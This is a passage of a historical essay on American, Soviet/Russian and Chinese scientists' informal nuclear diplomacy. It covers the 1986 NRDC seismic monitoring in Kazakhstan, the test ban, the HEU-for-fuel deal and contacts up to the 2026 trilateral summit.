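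Congress ordered the US Department of Energy to do its own study. In 1992 the department questioned the value of counting destroyed warheads when nobody knew how many the Soviet Union had started with, though it did not dispute the group's method. Steve Fetter, a physicist in the joint study, had a partial answer. Most of the plutonium in both arsenals came from reactors built with graphite blocks. Neutrons gradually change the trace elements in graphite, so analyzing a sample gives a rough estimate of how much plutonium a reactor has made over its lifetime. An American laboratory later confirmed that the technique was accurate, but no arms control agreement has yet used it.

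The group published much of its work in *Science & Global Security*, a journal that Sagdeev had proposed and which first appeared in 1989. During the planning, the Soviet scientists asked that the American editors have a veto over Soviet articles, so that their own authorities could not force them to print propaganda.

### What else moved Gorbachev

Cost is the most obvious alternative explanation. Podvig agrees that military spending strained the Soviet economy heavily, but he found that the response to SDI added little to the burden, because few of the projects were new and most never got beyond paper. Shifting money to civilian uses became prominent in internal discussions only around 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. Economic trouble therefore explains Gorbachev's wish to end the arms race better than it explains his change of position in 1987. But it would also have made cheap countermeasures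 more attractive, so the scientists' advice and the shortage of money may have reinforced each other.

Gorbachev's nuclear diplomacy began before the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986. He had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and, in January 1986, had proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by 2000. The accident could have strengthened his resolve before Reykjavik, but the participants do not describe it as a turning point.

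Gorbachev's own convictions are harder to separate from the scientists' influence, because he chose to listen to them. At a meeting in February 1987, Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, asked him how many nuclear weapons it would take to deter him. Gorbachev answered, "one". Von Hippel realised that Soviet reformers were using him "to provide foreign support for their proposals". When he was on his way to give a speech in front of Gorbachev that month, Kokoshin urged him to say more about "nonoffensive defence", the idea that armies in Europe should give up the tanks and other weapons they would need for an invasion.

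In October 1987 von Hippel and three West European specialists wrote to Gorbachev to recommend cutting such weapons to equal, lower levels. He replied that this was very close to his own view. An American group that included von Hippel also suggested that the Soviet Union withdraw 1,000 tanks without waiting for a treaty. Von Hippel dates the suggestion to September 1988 in his article and to May 1987 in the interview. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced a cut of 5,000 tanks.

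Gorbachev went much further than the Americans had suggested, so they probably did not persuade him to begin. They may have helped him defend his policy at home and make it believable abroad. The case for their influence is stronger for the demonstrations. It is hard to see who other than Velikhov and Cochran would have taken American congressmen to a secret Soviet radar or put a foreign detector on top of a nuclear missile.

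## 1985–1996: American seismometers at a Soviet test site

On 30 July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He promised to hold off until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times anyway, and Soviet tests did not resume until February 1987. During the moratorium, American seismologists working for an environmental group set up instruments around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Soviet government let them in, and the US government allowed them to go, although it opposed the complete test ban they hoped to bring closer.

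### Why Washington refused

American officials said that Moscow had stopped testing only after deploying a new generation of warheads. They argued that the United States still had to test warheads for its MX and Trident II missiles, as well as an X-ray laser for missile defence that a nuclear explosion would power. The complaint about timing had some merit. *The Politics of Verification* (1993), by van der Vink and Paine, counts 61 Soviet underground explosions and 62 American ones from 1984 to 1987, so the two countries' totals were nearly equal despite a Soviet halt of nearly nineteen months.

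Officials also said that nobody could verify a moratorium, and hinted that the Soviet Union was cheating with small tests in Kazakhstan. They were already accusing it of "likely" violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country had ratified the treaty, but both said they were observing it.

The accusation depended on how seismologists estimate the power, or yield, of an explosion. They measure the size of its seismic waves and apply a formula:

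magnitude = A + B log(yield) + correction for the site

The constants A and B come from explosions of known yield. The Americans had derived them mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The rock under Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there, and the Nevada formula overestimates its yield. When analysts applied that formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, they got 300 kilotons. In 1977 the scientific advisers of the US Air Force's monitoring centre agreed that the estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction, but they recommended only about half of what the data suggested because they wanted to be sure they never underestimated a Soviet test.

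The estimates also had random error, which a country that cheated could not control. The government described them as accurate to within a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton explosion would nearly always register between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really be 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or below, and an equal chance of registering above 600.

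Stations inside the Soviet Union would have reduced the error, because they could also record types of seismic wave that are harder to measure from abroad. If three independent measurements are each good to a factor of two, their average is good to a factor of about 1.5 (2 to the power 1/√3). In 1979 the United States had proposed putting one such station in Obninsk. The Soviet Union accepted, but by then the United States had restricted technology exports after the invasion of Afghanistan, and it withdrew the offer.

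The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Inspectors lower a cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb and time how quickly the shock wave crushes it. The testing country must announce the explosion and let inspectors prepare for it, so the method cannot catch a secret test. A Pentagon official who had handled nuclear arms control wrote in 1988, soon after leaving, that colleagues who wanted to slow progress towards a ban saw the method's "inherent limitations" as "virtues".

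Paine was involved in this dispute, having worked on test-ban legislation in Congress, but the official was describing his own side. Scientists with less at stake also thought the technical objection was out of date. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, concluded that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a complete ban as well as the United States had demanded in 1963.

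### From Copenhagen to Kazakhstan

In October 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who advised Gorbachev, attended a conference in Copenhagen for the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth. He proposed that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, with money from people worried about nuclear war. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said, though they would need permission from both governments. Frank von Hippel, who was also there, offered to look for Western partners.

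Von Hippel found three candidates, as he recalls in his interview with Kurokawa: Jack Evernden, a senior seismologist at the US Geological Survey; Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international association of legislators; and Thomas Cochran of the NRDC, the environmental group, who was developing his own monitoring plan. In April 1986 he went to Moscow with two of the parliamentarians, who urged the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to keep the moratorium going. Afterwards von Hippel told Velikhov about the candidates, and Velikhov proposed inviting them all to Moscow.

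At the workshop in May, two of the candidates dropped out. The Reagan administration would not let the Geological Survey take part, and the parliamentarians could monitor a moratorium only if the United States joined it. The NRDC needed no one else's approval, and Cochran proposed that it and the Soviet Academy of Sciences run stations together around both countries' test sites. He had brought the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, who could sign an agreement on the spot, and Paine, who then worked for Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman campaigning for a test ban. Velikhov spent the weekend consulting colleagues and seeking government approval, then signed.

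The NRDC quickly raised $1 million from American foundations. Charles Archambeau, a seismologist who had designed a monitoring system for the parliamentarians, approached Jonathan Berger of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, and Berger recruited the American team. DeWind's connections in the Reagan administration helped speed up permission to ship the instruments. The team reached Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986 and put portable seismometers on a granite outcrop about 200 kilometres from the test site. Over time the Americans and their Soviet colleagues built three stations around the site, with permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise.

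Gorbachev then had second thoughts. He asked Velikhov to brief the Politburo, where hardliners strongly opposed letting foreigners monitor Soviet nuclear activities when the United States was offering nothing in return. After the meeting, Gorbachev suggested dropping the project. "Sorry, boss, they're already there," Velikhov replied. Velikhov himself told von Hippel this story, which makes him look good. He had also sought official approval in May, so somebody in the government must have known about the project. But the story would explain why the NRDC's speed mattered, since waiting for an official American partner would have given the Politburo time to stop the project.

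That same month Velikhov held an international scientists' meeting in Moscow to show Soviet leaders that the world had noticed their moratorium. The seismologists brought their first recordings, which showed earthquakes but no tests. Von Hippel explained to Gorbachev how scientists could verify a complete test ban and found him reserved, but *Pravda* put the meeting on its front page the next day.

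Soviet seismologists did not make their reciprocal visit to Nevada until 1988, when the NRDC was able to invite them. Stations on federal land around the American test site gave the project the symmetry that Soviet hardliners had found lacking in 1986.

### Finding an explosion inside an earthquake

Opponents of a ban had suggested that the Soviet Union could wait for an earthquake and fire a bomb while the ground was still shaking. High-frequency recording made such a test much harder to hide. A large earthquake tears along a fault for several seconds or more and releases most of its energy in slow vibrations. A small explosion is over almost at once and releases relatively more of its energy in fast vibrations. If seismologists filter out the slow vibrations, the earthquake's signal shrinks and the explosion stands out.

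Von Hippel showed Gorbachev an example recorded in Norway on 14 September 1979, which Ringdal had published two years earlier in *Teleseismic detection at high frequencies using NORSAR data* (1984). Waves from a magnitude 5.8 earthquake near Kamchatka reached the instrument first. Much weaker waves from a magnitude 3.8 event at Semipalatinsk, some 4,000 kilometres away, arrived about a minute later. The earthquake hid them completely at frequencies between 1.2 and 3.2 vibrations a second, but the Semipalatinsk signal was the larger between 3.2 and 5.2.

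Participants' accounts differ on what caused that signal. In his 2013 article, von Hippel called it the detonation of 500 tons of chemical explosive. In the 2019 interview and the 2026 article he wrote with Sagdeev and Cochran, he called it a nuclear test. Ringdal had called it only a "presumed explosion".

The 2013 version is right. *A Study of Small Magnitude Seismic Events During 1961–1989* (2001), by two Russian seismologists and an American, Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, compares old recordings from Central Asia with the dates of Soviet nuclear tests, which Russia had by then published. It finds no nuclear test to match the event of 14 September 1979 and lists it as a chemical explosion, noting that Western researchers had mistaken it for a nuclear one. It gives no yield, so the figure of 500 tons depends on von Hippel.

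The recording still shows a small explosion inside a large earthquake, so the mistake does not weaken the case for high frequencies. But it does show the difficulty of telling chemical explosions from nuclear ones. Of the 29 chemical explosions that Khalturin and colleagues identified at the test site, Western publications had wrongly reported more than half as nuclear tests. Ringdal (1989) judged that instruments in Norway could detect a normal Semipalatinsk explosion of less than a kiloton, but warned that identifying such a small event was harder.

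Stations close to the site offered some help. In September 1987 the joint team set off chemical explosions of known size to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which the dispute over Soviet yields had lacked. A station 255 kilometres away clearly recorded a blast of only ten tons, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand were arriving at about the same time. Muffling a test in a cavern was also less effective at high frequencies. Seismologists estimated that a cavern could weaken slow vibrations by a factor of about 70 but fast ones by a factor of only seven to ten.

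Seismologists still disagreed about how far results from Kazakhstan would apply to the rest of the Soviet Union. Nobody could be sure of telling a muffled test of a kiloton or less from a mining blast. Whether that made a ban unverifiable depended on how much a government thought its rival could gain from tests that small.

Later evidence suggests that Gorbachev observed the moratorium. Khalturin and colleagues examined 71 small events on or near the site that regional stations had recorded between 1961 and 1988, including 31 nuclear tests that earlier lists had documented poorly. None of the 71 occurred during it.

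### When the tests resumed

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing at Semipalatinsk on 26 February 1987. It had invited the Americans to confirm that the site was quiet and did not want them measuring its weapons from close by, so it required them to switch off the nearby stations during its tests. The stations could still record earthquakes and chemical explosions.

Moscow was more relaxed about instruments farther from the test site. An earlier paper by Khalturin's group, *A Study of Small Explosions and Earthquakes Near the Semipalatinsk Test Site* (1994), mentions NRDC recordings made about 200 kilometres from the site in 1987 and 1988, and newer stations more than 1,000 kilometres away that had supplied data since 1988. IRIS, an American university consortium, installed the more distant stations. According to Hansen (1989), four IRIS stations inside the Soviet Union had provided excellent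 recordings of recent explosions at Semipalatinsk by 1989. The Americans had failed to get such recordings at Obninsk ten years before.

The Soviet government gave the United States the yields of six Soviet tests and permission to publish them, but van der Vink and Paine report that the American government refused to release the figures. They would have helped outside scientists check the accuracy of seismic methods.

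### Six years to a law

In August 1986, about a month after the seismologists reached Kazakhstan, the House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided that the Soviet Union also refrained and accepted on-site inspections. Markey had displayed the first seismogram from Kazakhstan in the chamber. The administration fought the measure, and it did not become law.

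For the next four years the official talks were about measuring large tests rather than ending all testing. In 1988 Soviet scientists went to Nevada to watch a demonstration of CORRTEX, which measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently above the treaty limit. Soviet seismologists put it at 140, which was within the limit. Soviet negotiators accepted the method anyway. One foreign ministry official explained that after the moratorium failed, Moscow did not want to offend an administration whose agreement it needed on missiles and armies in Europe. The Senate approved the threshold treaty in September 1990, and President George H. W. Bush said that it had to be put into practice for an unspecified period before any further limits.

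By then Soviet testing was ending for other reasons. In 1989 two underground tests leaked radioactive material into the air, and people in Kazakhstan began a movement to close the Semipalatinsk site. The last test there was on 19 October 1989, and the last Soviet test anywhere was a year later, at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. The Kazakh republic closed Semipalatinsk in August 1991. That October Gorbachev declared another moratorium. Boris Yeltsin continued it after the Soviet Union broke up, but quietly ordered preparations for two to four tests in case it lapsed. France suspended its own tests in April 1992.

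In July 1992 Bush tried to head off Congress by limiting American tests to six a year. In September Congress passed an amendment by three senior senators, the Republican Mark Hatfield and the Democrats James Exon and George Mitchell. It stopped tests until July 1993, then allowed at most 15 more, mainly to make warheads safer, and ended testing in 1996 unless another country kept testing. (Von Hippel gives the final date as 30 September, van der Vink and Paine as 31 December.) It also told the next administration to prepare for negotiations on a complete ban. The senators had attached the amendment to the bill that funded the nuclear weapons programme, which Bush signed in October, shortly before he lost the presidential election.

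The United States never conducted any of the 15 tests. In May 1993 von Hippel and two other physicists, Sidney Drell and Ray Kidder, spent two days discussing them with the Department of Energy and its weapons laboratories. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary then concluded that none was necessary.

President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. A worldwide monitoring system checks compliance. The National Science Foundation's *Global Neighborhood Watch* (1996) reports that IRIS was helping to install the system's seismic stations.

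The treaty is still not in force, because nine of the states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. Until then, no member can demand an on-site inspection. But von Hippel and colleagues point out that since 1998 every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has complied with it, and North Korea has not tested since 2017. Both Trump administrations accused Russia and China of small secret tests. They offered no evidence against Russia, and the seismic evidence against China is ambiguous.

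### Sharing out the credit

The seismologists' influence is easiest to see in the House. Members who might support a verifiable test ban now had proof that Moscow would accept foreign instruments near its test site. But Markey and Paine had been working for a ban before the instruments arrived, and nobody knows how many votes the seismogram changed.

The project had less to offer an administration that wanted to keep testing. Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification was never the main obstacle to a ban. If they are right, the seismologists answered an objection that was not the White House's real reason for refusing one, which would explain why their success in Kazakhstan made so little difference to its position. The seismologists did not bring about Gorbachev's moratorium either, since it began two months before Velikhov spoke in Copenhagen, but they may have encouraged Gorbachev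 to extend it.

The Soviet collapse probably explains why the ban that failed in 1986 could pass in 1992. Russia had stopped testing, and the United States no longer faced the rival it had designed its new warheads for. Congress still had to act, because Bush wanted to keep testing. By then Congress had been arguing over a moratorium for six years, and supporters had an amendment ready for a bill that Bush was reluctant to veto.

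Von Hippel gives much of the credit to the public. In slides for a 2025 Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima, he asked whether politicians would listen to scientists and answered, "If the public is engaged, then it is more likely." His examples include the 1963 treaty, which followed widespread alarm about fallout and the discovery of radioactive strontium in the baby teeth of St Louis children. He calls it an environmental treaty rather than an arms control treaty because underground tests continued.

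In the 1980s the public pressure came from the movement to freeze the nuclear arms race, which drew about a million people to a demonstration in New York on 12 June 1982. Von Hippel believes that the movement influenced Gorbachev as well as Congress. Soviet leaders had thought the United States was run by its arms industry and its generals, and the demonstrations suggested that the public might press an American president to negotiate.

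His rule fits the House vote fairly well. It fits the White House less well, which kept testing throughout the movement's strongest years, and also the 1992 law, which came a decade after the great march. He also cites only successes. But some of the best evidence for his view comes from the Soviet Union, where the public was supposed to have little power. Soviet generals had kept Semipalatinsk open through Gorbachev's moratorium and the American seismologists' visits. Within about a year of the 1989 radioactive leaks, protests in Kazakhstan had forced Moscow to announce that it would stop testing there.

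## 1991–2026: Russian and American scientists after the Soviet collapse

In the last years of the Soviet Union, its scientists gained the freedom to travel, speak and organise, but Matthew Evangelista argues that they lost influence at the same time. He calls this the "paradox of state strength". In a closed, centralised state, few people outside the government reach the leader, but if they persuade him, he can change policy quickly because hardly anyone can obstruct him. In an open state such as the United States, almost anyone can reach a congressman or an official, and so can their opponents.

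In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), a study of nuclear testing and missile defence, Evangelista found that an international community of disarmament advocates had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy in the 1980s. After 1989 they could campaign more freely, but they were less effective at getting governments to do what they wanted.

His archival sources show how tightly the old system controlled scientists' travel abroad. In January 1960 the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences asked the party's Central Committee for permission to send a delegation to a Pugwash meeting in Geneva. The party's Secretariat took up the question four weeks later.

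The history of nuclear testing supports the argument fairly well. In May 1986 Evgeny Velikhov, who had direct access to Gorbachev, agreed to let American seismologists into Kazakhstan, and they arrived within about two months. Christopher Paine, the congressional aide who attended the negotiations, says Velikhov signed without clearance from Gorbachev or the Politburo, and in *Christopher Paine Oral History* calls this an extraordinary risk. Von Hippel and colleagues write that Velikhov spent the weekend seeking government approval. Both accounts could be true if he asked only lower officials. American supporters of a test ban could lobby anyone they liked but needed six years to get a law through Congress.

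Velikhov and his colleagues had spent much of the 1980s arguing that a space-based missile defence would not work. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, proposed that his country and the United States build a global missile defence together.

### Objections to the paradox

The years after 1989 are a poor test of whether the opening of the Soviet state reduced the scientists' influence. In the same period the economy collapsed, the Cold War ended, and Yeltsin replaced Gorbachev, who had listened to the scientists. Any of these changes could also have reduced their influence.

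The Brezhnev years are also hard to explain, because the state was just as closed then, yet the scientists achieved little after the ABM Treaty. Evangelista answers that they also needed a window of opportunity, a period when leaders were looking for a change of policy. His research compared issues with and without such windows, and with and without scientists pressing for change. But if access achieves little until a receptive leader arrives, the leader may matter more than the structure of the state.

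American scientists have sometimes got quick results too. In 1993, for example, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary decided against further nuclear tests soon after three physicists had discussed them with her department. Chen's statistics on open states are also some evidence against Evangelista's view.

### Turning warheads into reactor fuel

The most valuable idea from these contacts came in October 1991, as the Soviet state was falling apart. Between October 1990 and December 1993, American environmentalists and physicists held six workshops with Soviet, later Russian, weapons scientists. The organisers were Paine and Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, Frank von Hippel of the Federation of American Scientists, and Sergei Kortunov, a young official in the Soviet foreign ministry.

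The October 1991 workshop in Washington was originally going to be about how to verify the dismantling of warheads. Cochran had agreed on a joint study of the subject in about June with Viktor Mikhailov, a weapons physicist and deputy minister of atomic energy. Mikhailov proposed a long list of technical experts from his laboratories. After the failed coup in August, the organisers broadened the agenda to the future of the whole weapons complex.

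Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written a book on uranium markets, was not on the invitation lists that Paine later checked. As far as Paine remembers, Neff gave no presentation. He talked to Mikhailov during the breaks and suggested that the Soviet Union dilute the highly enriched uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as fuel for nuclear power stations. On 24 October he published the proposal in the *New York Times* as *A Grand Uranium Bargain* (Neff, 1991).

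Weapons uranium is typically about 90 per cent uranium-235, an isotope that makes up roughly 4 per cent of the uranium in power reactor fuel. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent, so mixing one tonne of weapons uranium with 26 tonnes of natural uranium makes 27 tonnes of reactor fuel. Paine says that he, von Hippel and the Russians had already discussed doing this. They had not worked out how to sell so much fuel without wrecking a market that Soviet exports were already depressing.

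Neff also had an idea for funding the deal. The US Department of Energy enriched uranium for power companies in plants that used enormous amounts of electricity. If it bought uranium that the Soviet Union had already enriched, it could run those plants less and pay for the purchase with the savings. *Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium (HEU) and Pu from nuclear weapons*, a 1992 article in a uranium trade journal, describes this scheme and says it had become part of an official umbrella agreement. The article is better evidence than the usual memoir because it connects Neff to the deal before anyone knew it would succeed.

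### How the proposal reached two presidents

Paine persuaded Senator Edward Kennedy, for whom he had worked, to invite Mikhailov to meet a group of senators after the workshop. Mikhailov told them that he wanted $400 million for a secure storage facility for plutonium from warheads, and another $100 million for the surrounding area. The United States later helped pay for a storage facility.

Jeffrey Hughes, a Columbia University researcher who interviewed Paine and has worked on a book about the deal, describes what happened next. Velikhov helped set up a meeting between Yeltsin and the heads of the weapons laboratories, who needed money for salaries, and Yeltsin agreed that the atomic ministry could sell its products. When Yeltsin met President George H. W. Bush at Camp David in February 1992, he offered to sell uranium and plutonium, and Velikhov, who came with him, supported the offer.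 Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, objected that the navy already had enough uranium. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, whom Velikhov had briefed beforehand, replied that companies wanted to buy it and could dilute it.

About a week later Secretary of State James Baker went to Moscow to discuss a deal with the Russian foreign minister. The unofficial stage had lasted about four months, and it was never purely track two, because Mikhailov was a serving official who could take the proposal straight to his ministry. The two governments then negotiated the quantities and terms, and in February 1993 signed an agreement covering 500 tonnes of uranium over twenty years.

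The agreement nearly failed several times. The American government gave its side of the trade to a uranium company it was preparing to privatize, which had a commercial interest in keeping control of Russian imports. In September 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security*, Yeltsin told President Clinton just before a press conference that he was about to announce the end of the deal. But deliveries continued until 2013. Russian uranium supplied about half the fuel used in American reactors and generated about 10 per cent of the country's electricity.

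Von Hippel and colleagues estimated that the highly enriched uranium (HEU) deal covered about 20,000 warheads and paid Russia $17 billion, or about 25 kilograms of uranium and $850,000 per warhead. Neff, in *Decision Time for the HEU Deal*, put the equivalent at 25,000 warheads. Both warhead counts are estimates that depend on how much uranium a typical warhead contains.

Neff probably made a difference. His proposal is dated, he is known to have spoken with the responsible official, and a government programme followed within months. This is much stronger evidence of influence than exists for the ABM Treaty. But Russia badly needed money, its weapons laboratories were looking for something to sell, and Washington feared that uranium would reach the black market, so the two governments might have thought of a sale without him. Neff gave them a workable plan when both could use one, and a slower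 agreement could have left far more uranium in poorly guarded buildings during Russia's worst economic years.

The deal is also hard to reconcile with the paradox of state strength, because it succeeded while the Russian state was weak. Velikhov still had access to a president, and the proposal gave Mikhailov's ministry an income. Mikhailov did not have to believe in disarmament to accept the deal, and Paine remembers that Mikhailov later published a memoir called *I Am a Hawk*.

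### An envelope in Kyiv

The December 1991 workshop met in Moscow in the week the Soviet Union broke up, and the group then travelled to Ukraine. One evening Cochran and Paine visited the chairman of a committee of the Ukrainian parliament. Cochran used the back of an envelope to work out the value of the uranium in the warheads that Russia was removing from Ukraine.

Paine believes this encouraged Ukraine to demand a share of the money and so helped delay the withdrawal of the warheads. The United States eventually paid Russia $60 million in advance, which allowed it to send Ukraine reactor fuel in return. Paine thinks the delay was for the better, because American policy neglected Ukraine. The US government wanted a single nuclear power to emerge from the Soviet Union as soon as possible, and from its point of view two private citizens had made that harder.

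### Warheads that nobody counted

The workshops achieved much less on their original subject, the verified dismantling of warheads. Paine says their contacts in Moscow persuaded the early Yeltsin government to propose mutual inspection and exchanges of data on warhead stockpiles. The Bush administration was not interested. For about a year the Department of Energy pressed its laboratory scientists to stay away from the workshops. Paine points out that American officials had demanded inspection for decades, at least partly because they expected Moscow to refuse.

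American officials began to attend the workshops in February 1992, and several participants joined the Clinton administration a year later. Robert Bell went to the National Security Council to run arms control, Kenneth Luongo became an assistant to O'Leary, and von Hippel joined the White House science office. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART5* (2021), an interview about von Hippel's time there, calls the administration's attempt to negotiate with Russia about warheads "half-hearted". Von Hippel left eight months earlier than planned. Sympathetic officials in an open government did not produce an agreement when its leaders gave the subject little priority.

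### Cooperation between the weapons laboratories

In the early 1990s American and Russian weapons laboratories also began working together. Hughes says that Yulii Khariton, who had protested the American measurements on the *Slava*, was the first to greet Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, when Hecker arrived to discuss cooperation.

The official warhead-test measurements of 1988 had helped prepare Russian and American scientists to work together after the Soviet collapse. Mikhailov, who had helped choose Soviet nuclear targets, told American colleagues that it felt very different to work beside people in the country he was targeting. In 1989 Velikhov took Cochran, Paine and von Hippel to Ozersk, a closed city in the Urals, to show them that the Soviet Union was beginning to shut down its plutonium reactors. The visit was a step towards the two governments' 1994 agreement to stop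 producing plutonium for weapons.

The largest part of the laboratories' joint work was material protection, control and accounting, which means putting uranium and plutonium behind barriers, restricting who can handle them, and measuring the stocks well enough to notice if some goes missing. The Soviet Union had relied mainly on guards, closed cities and fear of the secret police, which protected the material less well once the guards stopped being paid. Scientists with no background in diplomacy joined the effort. In *Sarah Scott Interview* (2017), Scott describes moving from chemical research at Los Alamos to the Russian programme as "a big transition".

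This cooperation was a government programme almost from the start. The scientists knew one another and often proposed the projects themselves, but governments employed them, paid for the equipment and decided which buildings they could enter. It could hardly have worked without government involvement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) summarises Jeffrey Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Because the work depended on the two governments, they could also end it when they fell out.

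### From Crimea to the end of New START

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States restricted contacts between the two countries' nuclear scientists. From 2015, Russia declined further American help with security at most of its nuclear sites. In October 2016 it suspended agreements on nuclear research and on disposing of surplus plutonium. By then Russia could pay for its own guards and fences, and its officials disliked being treated as recipients of aid.

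After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Washington also broke off its official talks with Moscow on strategic stability. The two sides had met three times during the Biden administration, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, but said it would observe the limits.

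New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein, in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), mentioned a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments discussed a successor. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted a source as saying there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would need long and meticulous work by experts (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

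### The risks for a Russian scientist

Russian researchers had reason to be careful even before 2014. In 2004 a Moscow court sentenced Igor Sutyagin, an arms control specialist at an institute of the Academy of Sciences, to 15 years for treason. He had supplied information about weapons to a British company and said it all came from published sources. He left prison in a spy exchange in 2010.

Since 2022 Russian authorities have prosecuted several physicists at one institute in Novosibirsk for treason. The physicists studied hypersonic flight. Two of them, Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, received sentences of 14 and 15 years in 2024. Their colleagues protested that the institute had already checked the accused's conference papers and published articles for secrets. Russia raised the maximum penalty for treason to life imprisonment in 2023.

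The prosecuted physicists were not taking part in arms control talks, and nobody has measured how many other scientists refused invitations because of the prosecutions. But a Russian scientist who discussed a sketch of a bomb's lock with an American, as Lev Artsimovich did in 1962, would now be taking a serious risk. Western governments have also added obstacles. In June 2022 the White House told American agencies to wind down research ties with institutions linked to the Russian government, including most of the places where a counterpart to Velikhov would work.

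### Which dialogues still meet

Since the summer of 2021, young American and Russian doctors and medical students have held informal monthly video calls through International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which American and Soviet cardiologists founded in 1980. Its director, Christ (2026), says in *Bridging Geopolitical Divides* that participants have gone on to write medical articles, attend UN meetings and join campaigns, but he does not claim that they have influenced either government. One of the organisers, Olga Trushina, is the granddaughter of Yevgeny Chazov, the organisation's Soviet co-founder. Chazov was Brezhnev's doctor and could speak to Soviet leaders in person, but there is no sign that the young doctors have comparable access.

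Officials are easier to meet at the Moscow Nonproliferation Conference, which a Russian think-tank holds every two years. In March 2026, 289 people from 49 countries attended, about half of them Russian. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency were there, and some sessions were closed to the public. The conference is a large track 1.5 meeting, where a foreign expert has a chance to talk to a Russian official but little of the privacy and continuity that Paul Doty's small group had in the 1960s.

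Pugwash held a workshop on the future of European security in Yerevan, Armenia, in August 2026. Russians can travel there without a European visa, but the public announcement does not show whether any attended. In October Pugwash's secretary general, the Argentine physicist Karen Hallberg, told the newspaper *Izvestia* that she opposed isolating Russia and that "we must keep the doors open for dialogue" (Bushin, *Хальберг выступила против изоляции РФ*, 2026). Her position is consistent with Pugwash's work since its first conference in 1957. It is also useful to the Russian government, which helps fund *Izvestia*'s website, much as Pugwash was useful to the Soviet press in the summer of that conference.

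Russian specialists also still publish abroad. In May 2026 the American *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* carried an article by Dmitry Stefanovich, a Moscow arms control researcher, which nuclear-news reposted as *The view from Moscow* (2026). He called for new, legally binding limits on warheads and the missiles and aircraft that carry them, and criticised Washington for treating China's growing arsenal as a matter of numbers. He assigns blame much as the Russian government does, so American readers learn something about Russian thinking but cannot easily tell how much of the argument is his own.

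None of these contacts has a documented effect on policy since 2022. Official diplomacy began to move in the autumn of 2026. On 11 November, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three governments were discussing limits on artificial intelligence in nuclear arsenals. Pugwash had held a workshop on the same subject in Rome in July, but there is no evidence that arguments made there reached the negotiators, and all three governments were already familiar with the subject.

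On 19 November Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals. The three countries disagree about who should cut their arsenals first. China has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

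If Evangelista is right, a small number of scientists might matter again, because power in Russia is once more concentrated in a few hands. A scientist would still need both access to Putin and permission to speak frankly with Americans. Velikhov had that kind of access and permission under Gorbachev, but he died in December 2024, and no Russian scientist is publicly known to have taken his place.

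## 1957–2026: American and Chinese scientists on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese specialists have discussed nuclear weapons in private since 1988. Their talks produced a bilingual glossary and helped train a generation of Chinese arms control experts. They may also have influenced China's decision to sign the 1996 test ban treaty. But the United States and China have never agreed to limit their arsenals, and their governments have rarely even discussed the subject officially.

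### Out of Pugwash and back

Zhou Peiyuan, a physicist with a doctorate from the California Institute of Technology, attended the first Pugwash conference in 1957 and several later ones. The Chinese Communist Party supervised its scientists much as the Soviet party did. *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences*, an article based on Chinese archives, describes how senior officials helped choose the participants, shape their message and set their objectives. The officials wanted to win over sympathetic foreigners, show solidarity with the Soviet Union and, in 1960, possibly open a back channel.

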